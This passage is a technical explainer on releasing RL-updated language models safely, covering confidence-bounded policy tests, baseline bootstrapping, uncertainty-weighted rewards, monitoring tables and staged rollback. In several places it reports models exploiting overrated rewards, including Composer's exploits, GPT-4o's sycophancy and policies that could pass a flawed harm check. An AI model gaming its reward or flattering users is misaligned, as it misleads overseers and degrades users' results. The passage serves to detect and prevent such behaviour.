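Thomas and colleagues tested three kinds of lower bound, with δ at 5%. On Mountain Car, a simulated driving task, the basic version of the algorithm needed 900 attempts to find a safe improvement when it used the bound with the fewest assumptions. A version that updates the policy repeatedly needed as few as 50 with an approximate bound. On this task, fewer than 0.6% of the policies that passed were worse than the minimum.

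The guarantee assumes that the logged reward is the one the company cares about and that users and tasks don't change. The probability ratios also multiply over steps, so long tasks can require a very large log. For a language model, serving the candidate to a small share of users and measuring the result directly is usually more practical.

Repeated updates weaken the guarantee. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's bound on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k updates from 2δ to kδ. With δ at 5%, this bound reaches 100% after 20 updates, or about four days at Composer's pace of one every five hours. To keep the total chance below 5% for a year at that pace, each test would need an error rate of about 0.003%, and about six times as much data as a test at 5% for the same margin.

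*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) replaces the current driving policy only when the lower bound on a candidate's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance, which ignores the error in that estimate. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) avoids this by calculating a lower bound on the difference between the two policies. A company that accepts a small loss in exchange for faster releases should also test against a fixed older version, because if each version can be half a percentage point worse than the last, 20 releases could lose 10 points.

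### Keeping the old policy where data is scarce

A release test accepts or rejects a whole policy, whereas *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) restricts individual actions. If the log contains an action fewer than N times in a given situation, the new policy must give it the same probability as the old policy did. The algorithm can redistribute the remaining probability freely among the other actions.

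In the three-answer example, a log of 1,000 answers would contain the overrated third answer about once. With N = 20, its probability stays at 0.1% and the other 99.9% goes to the second answer. The average true reward rises from 0.52 to 0.70, more than any KL penalty achieved. But in the two-completion example, both completions are common, so the algorithm would always suggest the long one, and the true reward would fall from 0.28 to 0.20. The method protects against errors from scarce data, but biased labels can still lead to a worse policy.

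The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions and a known old policy that collected the data, and it allows the new policy to fall slightly short of the old one. For a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, the formula requires an N of about 8 million to keep the shortfall to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. Laroche and colleagues used much smaller values in their experiments, such as 10 and 20. On the grid, ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes produced disastrous policies because it relied on moves that appeared only once or twice in the log. Even in its worst 1% of runs, the new method almost always did at least as well as the old policy.

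A language model rarely gives the same long response 20 times, so a company would have to count similar responses. Laroche and colleagues did something similar for a simulated helicopter, using the distance between situations to judge how alike they were. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the cut-off with a gradual limit that allows larger changes where the estimated error is smaller. It reports better average performance and safety.

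### Making the limit depend on uncertainty

Ziakas, Russo and Bose (2026), in *Aligning Flow Map Policies with Optimal Q-Guidance*, use a gradual limit to train simulated robots. Their method, Flow Map Q-Guidance, starts with a policy trained on recorded data and keeps a frozen copy. Two networks, called critics, score each action. The method shifts the frozen policy's action in the direction that raises the score fastest, and trains the new policy towards the result. The size of the shift is

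radius = 1 / (1 + cD)

Here D is the critics' disagreement about this action, divided by their average disagreement in the batch, and c sets the level of caution. With c = 1, the radius is 1 if the critics agree, 0.5 if their disagreement is average, and 0.25 if it is three times the average. Because the method measures distance from the frozen policy, the radius limits the total change. In the experiments, the distance levelled off near the radius.

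Since D is relative to the batch, the radius doesn't shrink if the critics become twice as uncertain about everything. An operator who wants it to shrink in that case would have to divide by a fixed number instead. The critics estimate an action's long-run return, so their estimates may differ over later situations as well as the immediate reward. To use the rule for single responses, a company would have to replace the critics with reward models. The robots succeeded 91% of the time, against 75% for robots trained with an earlier method, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptive radius.

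Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) study immediate rewards in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*. They trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data, and their scores for a single answer typically had a standard deviation of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 20.

They prove that if the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, the chance of ending up worse than the reference policy doesn't depend on the radius when the radius is small. A shorter step in the same direction makes a loss smaller but no less likely. To make it less likely, the algorithm has to change direction by giving less weight to uncertain rewards. Their method, RAPO, subtracts a weighted average from each reward and divides the result by the variance of the estimates. If two answers seem 0.1 better than average, but one estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other 0.3, the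 first gets nine times as much weight.

In the experiments, a separate reward model stood in for the true reward. The table shows the chance that the trained policy did worse than the reference:

| Model and method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, PPO | 16% | 20% | 38% |
| Pythia 1.4B, RAPO | 15% | 19% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, PPO | 28% | 47% | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, RAPO | 7% | 6% | 5% |

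The risk for PPO rises with the radius in these runs, so the theorem for small steps doesn't describe them. RAPO helped the Qwen model at every radius but made little difference to the Pythia model at the smaller radii. A bias shared by all the reward models would break the assumption that errors average to zero.

Uncertainty in the rewards can also affect how much weight GRPO gives each response. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) subtracts the estimated noise from the variance of a group's rewards. In the earlier group with rewards of 0.38, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.42, the variance is 0.0002. If each score has a standard error of 0.01, half of that variance is noise. The method then gives less weight to the responses with the least certain scores.

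*Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization* (2020) adjusts TRPO's trust region for gradient noise caused by limited logged data, but it does not correct errors in the reward.

### What to monitor

A company can measure some warning signs after every update, long before the slow checks are ready:

| Measure | What a rise or sudden change may mean | First response |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the previous version | One update moved too far | Reject the update |
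| KL divergence from the reference policy | Small updates have added up | Pause until more checks are ready |
| Learned reward minus freshly measured true reward | The policy is finding responses that the reward model overrates | Label recent responses and refit the reward model |
| Rates of edits, questions, refusals or failed tool calls | The policy has found an exploit, or users have changed | Read examples and compare with the old version |

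The third measure needs labels for random samples of responses from both the new and old versions, because only a change in the gap matters.

Behaviour rates are easy to track because a program can count them in every session. With 10,000 sessions per version, a fall from 60% to 55% in the share of responses with edits is about seven standard errors. Cursor caught one of Composer's exploits by watching this rate, whereas OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy in GPT-4o.

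### Testing on a signal that training did not use

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) adapt the release test to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. The policy learns to be helpful while keeping a cautious estimate of its average harm score below a limit. The trained policy then answers new prompts, and the algorithm accepts it only if an upper confidence bound on its average harm score is within the limit. If the policy fails this test, the developers can return to the base model.

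In 30 trials with an allowed error rate of 10%, the algorithm never returned a policy that exceeded the limit. Every candidate passed, however, so these trials don't show how well the test rejects bad policies. The same harm model supplied the training signal, the release test and the final check. If it underrates the harm in some kind of answer, a policy can learn to give such answers and still pass, even on new prompts. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts don't change much after release.

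More data can't fix a release test that has the same flaw as the training reward. In the two-completion example, acceptance rises from 34% to 38%, a difference of more than four standard errors with 5,000 suggestions from each version. An A/B test on acceptance would therefore strongly favour the new version, but checks on whether the code still worked a month later would show a fall from 28% to 26%.

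The company therefore needs evidence that it never uses in training, such as later code checks or expert reviews. It also needs to refresh that evidence, because if it compares hundreds of versions on the same hidden examples, the top score will be partly due to luck.

### Staged release and rollback

If the true reward takes a month to measure and the company updates every five hours, it will release 144 versions before it has the result for the first. In the meantime, it can limit both the total change since the last version that passed the slow check and the share of users who receive newer versions. If the true reward of each response lies between 0 and 1,

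fall in average true reward ≤ share of users × total variation

The formula assumes that both groups make similar requests and that responses don't affect later ones. If everyone gets the new version, a KL limit of 0.005 caps the fall at five percentage points, as before. If only a tenth of users get it, total variation and KL divergence can each be as high as 0.5 with the same cap on the average fall across all users. But users in the trial could still lose up to 50 points, so a small trial is a poor safeguard against dangerous failures.

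A staged release for the coding assistant might work like this:

1. Before release, reject any version that exceeds the KL limits or shows an unexplained change in behaviour rates.
2. Assign a random tenth of users to the new version and keep a similar group on the last version that passed the slow check.
3. Expand the release only if the lower confidence bound on the difference is above a loss that the company chose in advance.
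4. After a month, check how much code still works. If the new version passes, use it as the baseline for later tests.

Rolling back should require less evidence than expanding. If people prefer the new version in 47% of 400 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from 42% to 52%. This is a good reason to stop the expansion, even though it doesn't prove that the new version is worse. For a serious harm, a few confirmed cases may justify a rollback.

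The company also has to pause training when it rolls back. If it restores the policy from 20 updates ago but keeps the same reward model and similar data, the next 20 updates will probably produce much the same policy, in about four days at Composer's pace. It should therefore save the reward model, the optimiser's state and a record of the training data with every version. Restoring a model can also take time; OpenAI, for example, needed about 24 hours to bring back the earlier GPT-4o. The company should keep the bad version's logs, because correctly labelled examples from them can be used to correct the reward model's scores for responses it overrated.
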